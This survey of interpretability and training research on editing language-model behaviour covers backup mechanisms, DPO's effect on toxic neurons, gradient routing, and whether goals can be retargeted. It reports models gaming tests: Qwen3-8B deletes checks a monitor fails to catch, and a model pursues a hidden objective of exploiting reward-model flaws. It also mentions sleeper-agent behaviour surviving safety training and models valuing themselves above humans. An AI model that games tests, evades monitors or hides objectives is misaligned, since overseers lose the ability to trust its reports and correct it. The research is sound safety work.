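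"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which disabling the attention step in layer 18 made the attention step in layer 20 contribute much more than before. The paper names this effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward steps, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less once the score had already fallen. For edits to the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in score.

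Backup mechanisms make removal a misleading measure of importance. Suppose one layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score and another adds 4, and only the first has a backup, which restores 7 points when that layer is removed. Removing the first layer then lowers the score by 3 points, while removing the second lowers it by 4. A researcher using removal to find the main source of the answer would pick the second layer, even though the first normally contributes more.

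Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too much on any of them. But Chinchilla has backups even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components by accident, which would make backups useful during training.

The compensation was incomplete, so an edit to a component with a backup can still have some effect. When the researchers disabled attention in layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from late feed-forward steps that stopped suppressing the answer, rather than from other components taking over. The experiments tested factual recall, not dispositions, so the results may not apply to goals and values.

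There is some evidence, though, that refusal has backup mechanisms. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found features in a Gemma and a Llama model that were inactive on a harmful request until the researchers suppressed earlier features. These backup features then became active and contributed to refusal. A list of the features active during a behavior can therefore omit some that an edit would have to change.

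Removing a direction from every layer partly solves this problem, because it also blocks any later component from writing along that direction. It would miss a backup that uses a different direction, which may be one reason why removing several refusal directions from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing one.

The amount of redundancy seems to depend on the model. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that in four models, steering 28 to 48 percent of the components produced 88 to 101 percent of the effect of steering them all. Steering only the remaining components did very little in two of the models, but it produced 17.8 percent of the full effect in Mistral-3.2-Small and 34.6 percent in Qwen3-4B. This is weaker evidence about backups than removing components would provide, because a component that responds little to steering might still become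 active when others are missing.

Backups also use up a network's capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks in which dropout reduced the number of features by up to half. The proposed explanation is that each feature had to be spread across several neurons to survive dropout, which left room for fewer features. Wider networks lost fewer features. If the explanation is right, large models have room for backups that small ones don't, and edits that work in small models may be less thorough in large ones.

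### Training that goes around a behavior

Fine-tuning can stop a behavior without removing the mechanism that produced it. The best-known demonstration is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which applied direct preference optimization to GPT-2 medium, a small language model. This common kind of safety training shows a model pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more likely. In this case, each pair contained a toxic and a harmless continuation. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

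Each neuron in a feed-forward step writes a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. Some of GPT-2's neurons write vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely. Lee and colleagues found that these vectors had hardly changed. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated those neurons less.

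For example, suppose a neuron produces an insult whenever its input is above zero, and a provocative prompt gives it an input of 0.4. Preference training changes ten earlier layers so that each lowers the input by 0.05. The input is now −0.1, so the neuron doesn't produce the insult, although the neuron itself hasn't changed. It would produce the insult again if something raised its input above zero. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making a further small change to the trained model's weights, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

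Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) had already described something similar in small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count the occurrences of one letter in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using strings in which the second letter's count always exceeded the first's by the same number. The model could get the right answers by keeping its old method and adding a constant. They call such an addition a "wrapper".

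In these experiments, removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to disable the wrapper and bring back the old ability. A little training on the original task did the same. Tests on a language model trained on children's stories supported the result.

If fine-tuning added a bad disposition as a thin wrapper over the original model, an edit might remove it and leave the original model intact. But if the disposition comes from pretraining and fine-tuning only wrapped it, the disposition is still there, and editing the wrapper would make it active again.

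Jain and colleagues usually found that fine-tuning added wrappers in a few places, whereas Lee and colleagues found small changes throughout the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results differ because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, then disputed part of the original account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They compared four models, from GPT-2 medium to Llama 3.1 8B, before and after preference training. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values in the trained version and left the rest alone. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the training's effect, but it should have reproduced most of it if training worked mainly by quieting these neurons.

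The rest came from small shifts across almost all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of them moved the stream away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward toxicity by a smaller total amount. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity, toxicity fell below the preference-trained model's level in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and came close to it in the other two models.

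The two studies disagree about how training avoids toxic text, but both found that the vectors capable of producing it survive almost unchanged. A developer who tried to imitate safety training by reducing the activity of only the obvious neurons would get little of the benefit, although switching those neurons off completely would be a stronger intervention.

### Steering, prompting and training

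Steering is also inconsistent. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that it works on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others, which an average can conceal. For example, if steering against flattery raises a candor score by 2 points on seven out of ten prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other three, the average still rises by 1.1 points.

Ablation can be uneven too. As Joad and colleagues found, removing the direction for safety refusals left many refusals of other kinds in place.

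Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prompting or fine-tuning often works better than steering. The toxicity experiments by Yang and colleagues point the same way. They subtracted a toxicity direction from the final layer of each model and compared the result with preference training. They also tried a distributed edit, which shifts the activations of many neurons according to whether each one writes toward toxicity or away from it. These are the average toxicity scores, where lower is better:

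| Model | Unchanged | Steering | Preference training | Distributed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

Preference training outperformed steering in every model, though only narrowly in Gemma. The distributed edit did at least as well as preference training without changing any weights, which suggests that steering did worse here partly because it used only one direction at one layer. However, the distributed edit lowered a measure of how closely the models' text matched real Wikipedia passages by 5 to 13 percent, whereas preference training changed it by less than 2 percent.

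### Building the boundary during training

If ordinary training scatters a behavior across a network, a developer could change the training so that the behavior ends up in a known place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. The developer decides which part of the network each training example may change, whereas in ordinary training every example can change every weight.

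In its simplest form, the network has core weights $\theta_c$ and removable weights $\theta_r$. For a training example $z$ with loss $L(z)$, which measures how badly the model did on it, the update is

$$\theta_c \to \theta_c - \eta\, m_c(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_c}, \qquad \theta_r \to \theta_r - \eta\, m_r(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_r}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the masks $m_c$ and $m_r$ are usually 0 or 1. For an example the developer has labeled as flattery, $m_c = 0$ and $m_r = 1$. Both parts of the network help produce the answer, but the example updates only the removable part's weights. After training, the developer deletes that part.

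With perfect labels, it would be simpler to leave the flattering examples out. Gradient routing is useful when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a language model so that, in the middle layers, whatever it learned from predicting "California" had to go through a single dimension of the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not routed them. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, related learning seems to concentrate there too.

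Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons, for articles about biology. Deleting these parts removed more biology knowledge than training without the biology articles did, at the same level of general knowledge. One reason is that articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

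The removal was also durable. When the researchers trained the edited model on biology again, it needed 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology normally and then been treated with a standard unlearning method caught up in 50 steps. The main drawback was that the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent.

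Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

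*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to five billion weights. Each model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module gave nearly the same result as training a new model without that subject. The modular approach cost a fifth as much in total as training a separate model for each desired combination of subjects.

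With half the labels missing, the modules did much better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the edited model performed like an ordinary model that had stopped after 60 percent of its training, while the filtered model performed like one that had stopped after 85 percent. Neither figure could be close to zero, because a model trained on other subjects still learns a good deal about predicting any technical text.

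### Routing a disposition

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the tendency to cheat for a reward, which is closer to a bad disposition than knowledge of biology or Spanish is. They trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle that requires combining a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returned a solution and a program to test it, and received full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by substituting an easier puzzle.

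A monitor detected when the model wrote empty tests, but not when it deleted the check. When the researchers penalized the cases the monitor caught, the model stopped writing empty tests but deleted the check in about 26 percent of its answers. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating.

For gradient routing, Ward and colleagues froze the original weights and added two sets of new neurons to every feed-forward layer, one of which could be removed later. Training on answers that the monitor flagged changed only the removable set, while training on other answers changed both. Flagging an answer didn't change its reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. The researchers also trained the model with the removable set switched off, on separate programming problems where it couldn't cheat, so that it would work well without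 that set.

By the end of training, the complete model wrote empty tests in up to 38 percent of its answers. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, it almost never cheated in any of the three ways, and it solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The routing helped reduce cheating, since the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time when the researchers let every answer update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set.

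Cheating that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning full reward by writing empty tests, so training put little pressure on it to find other methods. In some simpler environments, undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and deletion greatly reduced it too. Absorption could explain this, but the evidence for it is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish part of their model even when nothing forced it to, whereas Ward and colleagues saw no clear separation of this kind.

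Ward and colleagues also compared routing with steering and prompting in the puzzle experiment. They used either steering or a prompt to push the model toward cheating during training, then stopped afterwards, hoping it would not need to learn the tendency itself. Both methods reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with routing. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, prompting did as well as routing, and steering did worse.

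A larger test trained Qwen3-32B on records of a stronger model's work on programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labeled a fifth of the ones that did. When told explicitly to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never cheated, while a model trained only on honest records cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods cheated less than about 5 percent of the time, and routing had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model with each method, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

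Routing sometimes fails. Honest answers also update the removable neurons, so deleting them can remove useful skills. If the model comes to cheat on every problem, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. If the removable part learns too narrowly from detected cheating, deleting it will leave other kinds of cheating in the model.

### What the developer has to know beforehand

Gradient routing avoids several obstacles to editing a finished model. The developer doesn't have to find the behavior, because training has put it in a chosen place. The core also learns to work without the removable part. In the biology experiment, relearning was slow because the core had learned little biology, so retraining had no intact mechanism to reactivate.

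However, the developer has to choose the masks before or during training, which requires some way of recognizing the behavior. Absorption makes this easier, since a monitor that detects one kind of cheating can help to remove others. But the monitor still has to detect some examples, and a developer who never thought to look for flattery would have no flattering examples to route.

Ward and colleagues added their neurons to an already pretrained model, so deleting them can remove only what later training put there. Persona directions form early in pretraining, so localizing a cruel persona might require routing from the beginning. Roland and colleagues did route during pretraining, but they don't know whether later chat training would preserve or erode the separation.

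They also caution that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Cruelty is a difficult case because a model needs some understanding of cruelty to write villains and recognize abuse. A developer could route only the examples in which the assistant itself is cruel, but would then have to anticipate how a cruel assistant would behave.

If nobody anticipated a bad value, the network has no removable part for it. The developer still has to search the finished network, where the value may share directions with useful features, have backups, or remain intact after training meant to remove it.

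## Whether goals are stored the way traits are

Nearly every edit so far has targeted a trait, such as refusal, flattery or a habit of cheating. The argument for clean editing depends on its fourth premise, that what holds for such traits also holds for goals. The main reason to doubt this is that a trait affects each response, whereas a goal shows in choices made over many steps, and those choices depend on what the system believes about its circumstances.

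*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers models' preferences from their moves in games, separates how an agent values outcomes from how it evaluates actions. A utility function $U(o)$ gives the worth of an outcome $o$ to the agent. An action value $Q(s,a)$ gives the utility the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then makes the best choices it can:

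$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(o) \mid s, a\,\right].$$

For the coding agent whose goal is to get its changes approved, $U$ is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is the chance of approval. The agent puts that chance at 0.9 if it writes sound code. If it tries to tamper with the tests, it puts the chance at 0.2 when they are locked and 0.95 when they are editable. The same goal therefore leads it to write sound code when the tests are locked and to tamper with them when they are editable.

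Researchers find a trait's direction by comparing activations from responses with and without the trait. For an agent that tampers with tests, that comparison could easily give them a direction for the belief that the tests can be edited. Changing that belief would stop the tampering only until the agent found another way to get approval. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, which made a small model give away more money in economic games, shows that a direction can affect choices as well as style, but not that it can change what an agent pursues over a long task.

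Whether a developer could change $U$ itself depends on how a network holds its goals. Two proposals from 2022 give nearly opposite answers.

### A search with a replaceable target

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, described the more hopeful possibility that an advanced AI system works by general-purpose search. Such a system would consider possible actions, predict their results and pick the action that best serves a target. If the same procedure can serve any target, a developer can replace the target and leave the procedure alone. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

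In the notation above, the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q$, and the developer replaces $U$ with another function. If the coding agent's target changes from "approved" to "correct", it stops tampering with tests, writing misleading summaries, and using any other trick to win approval, including tricks nobody had thought to check for. Its programming skill stays the same. This single edit would pass the tests of effect, specificity and coverage together, which no edit to a trait has done.

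The plan assumes that training produces a general-purpose search and that the system has an internal concept of whatever the developer wants it to aim at, such as the user's intentions or corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction). Wentworth expects the system to have such a concept because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The developer would have to find both the search and the concept, then connect them.

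Wentworth admits that the developer would probably have to compose the target in the system's own internal terms, and would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search could pursue something bad. Wentworth also admits that a slightly wrong target might be disastrous in a system much more capable than people, and that either assumption could be false, but adds that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous.

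Retargeting also differs from removing a value, because a search without a target has no basis for choosing anything, while a model that no longer flatters can still answer questions. A developer therefore has to replace the old goal, which requires knowing what the new one should be.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people worry about will contain a search of this kind. Search takes so much computation that no model can compare $10^{100}$ plans, and if it compares only ten, its behavior depends mostly on which ten it came up with. Suppose the coding agent's habits lead it to ten plans that all weaken the tests. Retargeting the search from approval to correctness would make the agent choose the plan with the best code, but that plan would still weaken the tests.

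Efficient searches also rely on heuristics, quick estimates of how promising an option is, and these can be specific to a goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics estimate whether a move is likely to win. Those heuristics would be little help if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that a search can generate heuristics as it needs them. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the target, which is a useful estimate wherever the target is. A search can also call itself to solve smaller problems, and to change the overall goal, the developer would need to change only the outermost call.

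Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to what they were trained on, with search in a minor role. Shah also thought that someone with full access to an adult's brain could not retarget the person. Wentworth disagreed, because people already take on very varied tasks at work, but expected the retargeted person to pursue the target single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human.

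### Many influences and no single target

Quintin Pope, who joined Belrose in arguing that AI is easy to control, proposed a different account of human values with Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, defines shards as influences on decisions that were formed by past rewards and are activated by particular contexts. If someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, making them more likely in similar company. Over the years, many such influences add up to what we call valuing friendship.

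One way to write this down is to give each action a score,

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \sum_i g_i(s)\, b_i(a),$$

where $g_i(s)$ is how strongly situation $s$ activates shard $i$, and $b_i(a)$ is how much that shard favors action $a$. In the coding agent, locked tests might activate a shard for careful programming, editable tests a shard for altering them, and a message from a reviewer a shard for sounding reassuring. Each of these habits grew because it led to approval during training, but nothing in the network represents approval as an aim. Deleting the shard for altering tests would stop the tampering and leave the misleading summaries as they were.

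If shard theory is right, goals are stored in much the same way as traits. The fourth premise would then be roughly true, but that would help the developer little, because an edit to a goal would have the same gaps in coverage as an edit to flattery. If Wentworth is right, goals are stored quite differently from traits and the premise is false as stated. A clean edit would still be possible, but for a reason unrelated to the evidence from traits.

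*shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits simple kinds of learning such as conditioning, but leaves out top-down influences that make the learning of values less local. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book starts choosing differently in restaurants, supermarkets and friends' kitchens, without a separate reward in each place. The theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed procedure for identifying a shard in a network.

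Shards may not stay separate, either. A shard that uses planning can keep others from becoming active, as when someone who wants to be healthy takes a route that avoids the candy store. The inactive shards are no longer reinforced, so they weaken. A system that began with many separate habits could therefore end up with something close to a single target. The two accounts might then describe different stages of the same system, and experiments on weak models could be misleading about strong ones.

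### Goals in a maze-solving network

The most direct evidence comes from a small agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 3.5 million weights that guides a mouse through a maze. The network sees a picture of the whole maze and picks one move at a time. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

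A formula based on three distances correctly predicted the mouse's choice in 82.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for how far it had to walk. An agent that planned the quickest route to its reward would have no reason to take straight-line distance into account. The researchers had predicted the effect of straight-line distance from shard theory, which implies that seeing cheese nearby should activate cheese-seeking more strongly.

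About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. They tested these channels by replacing the activations in them with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

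They could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation in one channel to a high value at a chosen spot, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The mouse often went to that part of the maze. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a square, then averaging over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes. This gave 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

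These scores are per move, so a mouse that makes the right move with probability 0.647 each time has only about a 1.3 percent chance of completing a ten-move path without an error, though it might still get there by a detour. The redirection was also weaker for squares further from the route to the top right corner.

Removing a goal also partly worked. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, both with the mouse on its starting square. Subtracting this vector from the activations throughout the run made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top right corner had an effect only when added, which attracted the mouse to the corner.

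Wentworth's side can point out that changing one number redirected the agent without impairing its ability to walk through a maze. Shard theorists can point out that the network had at least two goals, that the maze's layout affected which one prevailed, and that many channels carried the cheese's position. An earlier account of the work, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, also reports that setting one channel to zero only slightly weakened cheese-seeking, and that edits to channels 55 and 42 had very different effects. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's goals were "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

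These edits probably didn't change a goal, though. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place, and the edited mouse often behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. This suggests that the subtraction mostly kept the network from detecting the cheese. Likewise, a high value in channel 55 may give the network a false location for the cheese, which would change where the mouse goes without changing its goal.

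One could reply that in a network this simple, the mouse's motivation is just the circuit that draws it to wherever the cheese seems to be, and there is no further fact about what it wants. That is a reasonable view of an agent with no memory. The distinction between goals and beliefs matters more for an agent that can look for jewels in the kitchen, find none and go back to searching the house. Editing only that agent's beliefs about where the jewels are would delay it without changing its goal.

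The cheese vector from the maze work led the researchers to conjecture that similar arithmetic could deeply change properties such as niceness in language models. Turner put the chance that it could quickly remove or modify a language model's values at 60 percent, then revised it to 35 and later to 65 as results came in. Work on persona vectors has since confirmed that such arithmetic can modify a model's character, though the evidence that it can remove a value is much weaker.

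### An audit for a hidden objective

The clearest case of a goal in a language model is one that researchers trained into it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had other researchers look for it. Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, often have flaws, and the hidden objective was to exploit them. The model first learned about these flaws, then learned to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

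This fits the definition of a goal better than flattery or refusal does. The target outcome was always a high score from a reward model, and the behavior depended on what the model believed would produce that score.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective or how it got there, and three found it. The successful techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, and searches of the training data. So a goal can leave traces inside a model that investigators can read. But because the teams had several kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough. Detecting an objective is also much easier than removing it.

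An edit could also remove one of the beliefs behind the model's objective and leave the objective itself in place. Suppose the model believed that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them. A developer could edit that belief, using methods like those for facts about the Space Needle, and the model would stop adding chocolate to soup but still exploit the other reward-model flaws it knew about. Good behavior in ordinary tests would not prove that the objective was gone, either. The sleeper agents' hidden behavior, for example, survived safety training.

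### Whether models have utility functions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary language models, with no objective deliberately hidden in them, already have preferences consistent enough for a single utility function to describe. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeating each question with the order reversed.

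Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by the combined spread of the curves:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ has mean 1, $y$ has mean 0, and both have variance 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

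This formula fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Such cycles occurred less than 1 percent of the time in the largest. Some preferences were disturbing, such as a model valuing itself above humans. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

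Consistent preferences don't by themselves show that a model has a goal. A program that always chooses whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet has perfectly consistent preferences, with no cycles, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. To show that a utility function describes a model's goal, researchers need to show that the model acts on it.

The evidence on that point is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' measured utilities and their behavior. It cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice to users and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An agent with a goal should work harder, or at least differently, for outcomes it prefers, so these preferences seem more like opinions than goals.

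The utilities also depend on what the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put questions of the same kind to five models, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across these settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. If a model asked directly treats ten lives in one region as equal to one in another, a change of that size would turn the ten into about 25 or about four. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

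In a related test of how models rank countries, the small Llama model's rankings changed least between contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed most. So as models grow more capable, their preferences may become more consistent within one kind of question but vary more between tasks.

If so, a developer who located a preference by asking direct questions and edited it there might miss the version that matters when the model is writing a report, as with traits that differ between personas. But these results don't establish that models have many separate values. A model with the single goal of writing something suitable would also choose differently for Reddit than for a newspaper, just as the coding agent behaves differently when the tests are locked.

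*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers fluctuated around a stable center, and the centers for advanced models lay close together, mostly outside the range of human national groups. Some values shifted with a prompt, while others required changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues infer that the values prompting didn't shift are deeply anchored in a model's parameters. But their evidence is behavioral, and it can't distinguish a value stored in one place from one spread across every layer.

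Changing a preference by training is easier than locating one. Mazeika and colleagues modified a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced political bias even in new scenarios. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a more exact test, in which an open model was trained to have a chosen degree of risk aversion. For example, someone risk-averse enough to value money in proportion to its square root prefers a guaranteed $50 to a 50% chance of $120, because $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ is more than $0.5\sqrt{120} \approx 5.5$. Someone indifferent to risk would take the gamble, which is worth $60 on average.

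The model answered with a single token, so its probability of choosing option $i$ was

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score it gave that option's label. Economists use the same formula to estimate people's utilities from their choices. Applied to the model's scores on menus that it had not seen in training, the formula recovered both of the levels of risk aversion that the researchers had installed. This is good evidence that training can write a specified preference into a model and that the preference generalizes to similar choices. But it concerns the model's immediate answer, before any reasoning, and an agent's goal has to survive a great deal of reasoning.

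### Moral concepts and the value axis

A developer could retarget a search at "what is kind" or "what is fair" only if the model had usable concepts of kindness and fairness. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six classifiers on the activations of small models that had received no chat training. Each classifier learned to recognize one kind of moral content, such as care and harm, fairness and cheating, or loyalty and betrayal, and gave a direction for it in the model's activation space.

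The six moral directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matching set of concepts unrelated to morality. Ablating one moral direction would therefore remove at least 6 or 7 percent of another's squared length on average. The direction for a conflict between care and authority, as when a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, came partly from the directions for care and authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

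This makes Wentworth's assumption about concepts somewhat more plausible. But the classifiers only show that moral content can be read from the activations, not what the model does with it.

A goal-directed system might also track how well it is doing. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the assistant had worked out the criterion, they took its next paragraph and subtracted the average activation before it met the criterion from the average afterward. The resulting direction also distinguished text before and after the criterion was met for criteria they had not used to compute it.

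The direction appears to reflect whether the model is on the right track. On math problems, activation along it was higher when the model said it was confident and dropped just before the model reconsidered its approach. The direction also affects behavior. Strengthening it through steering made the model persist with its current approach and write fewer comments in its code, while weakening it made the model backtrack more.

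Training can change what the signal responds to. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". Afterwards, the preferred word had the highest value of the listed options in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. When they told these models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models also explained their code less, as if the word had made them more confident in an unrelated task.

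This axis seems to represent confidence in the current approach rather than how desirable an outcome is, although it may sound more like an editable goal than any other structure researchers have found in language models. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in the user's list, the model didn't choose it more often. If the axis does represent confidence, lowering the value along it in an agent with a bad goal might only prompt the agent to try another way of reaching the same goal.
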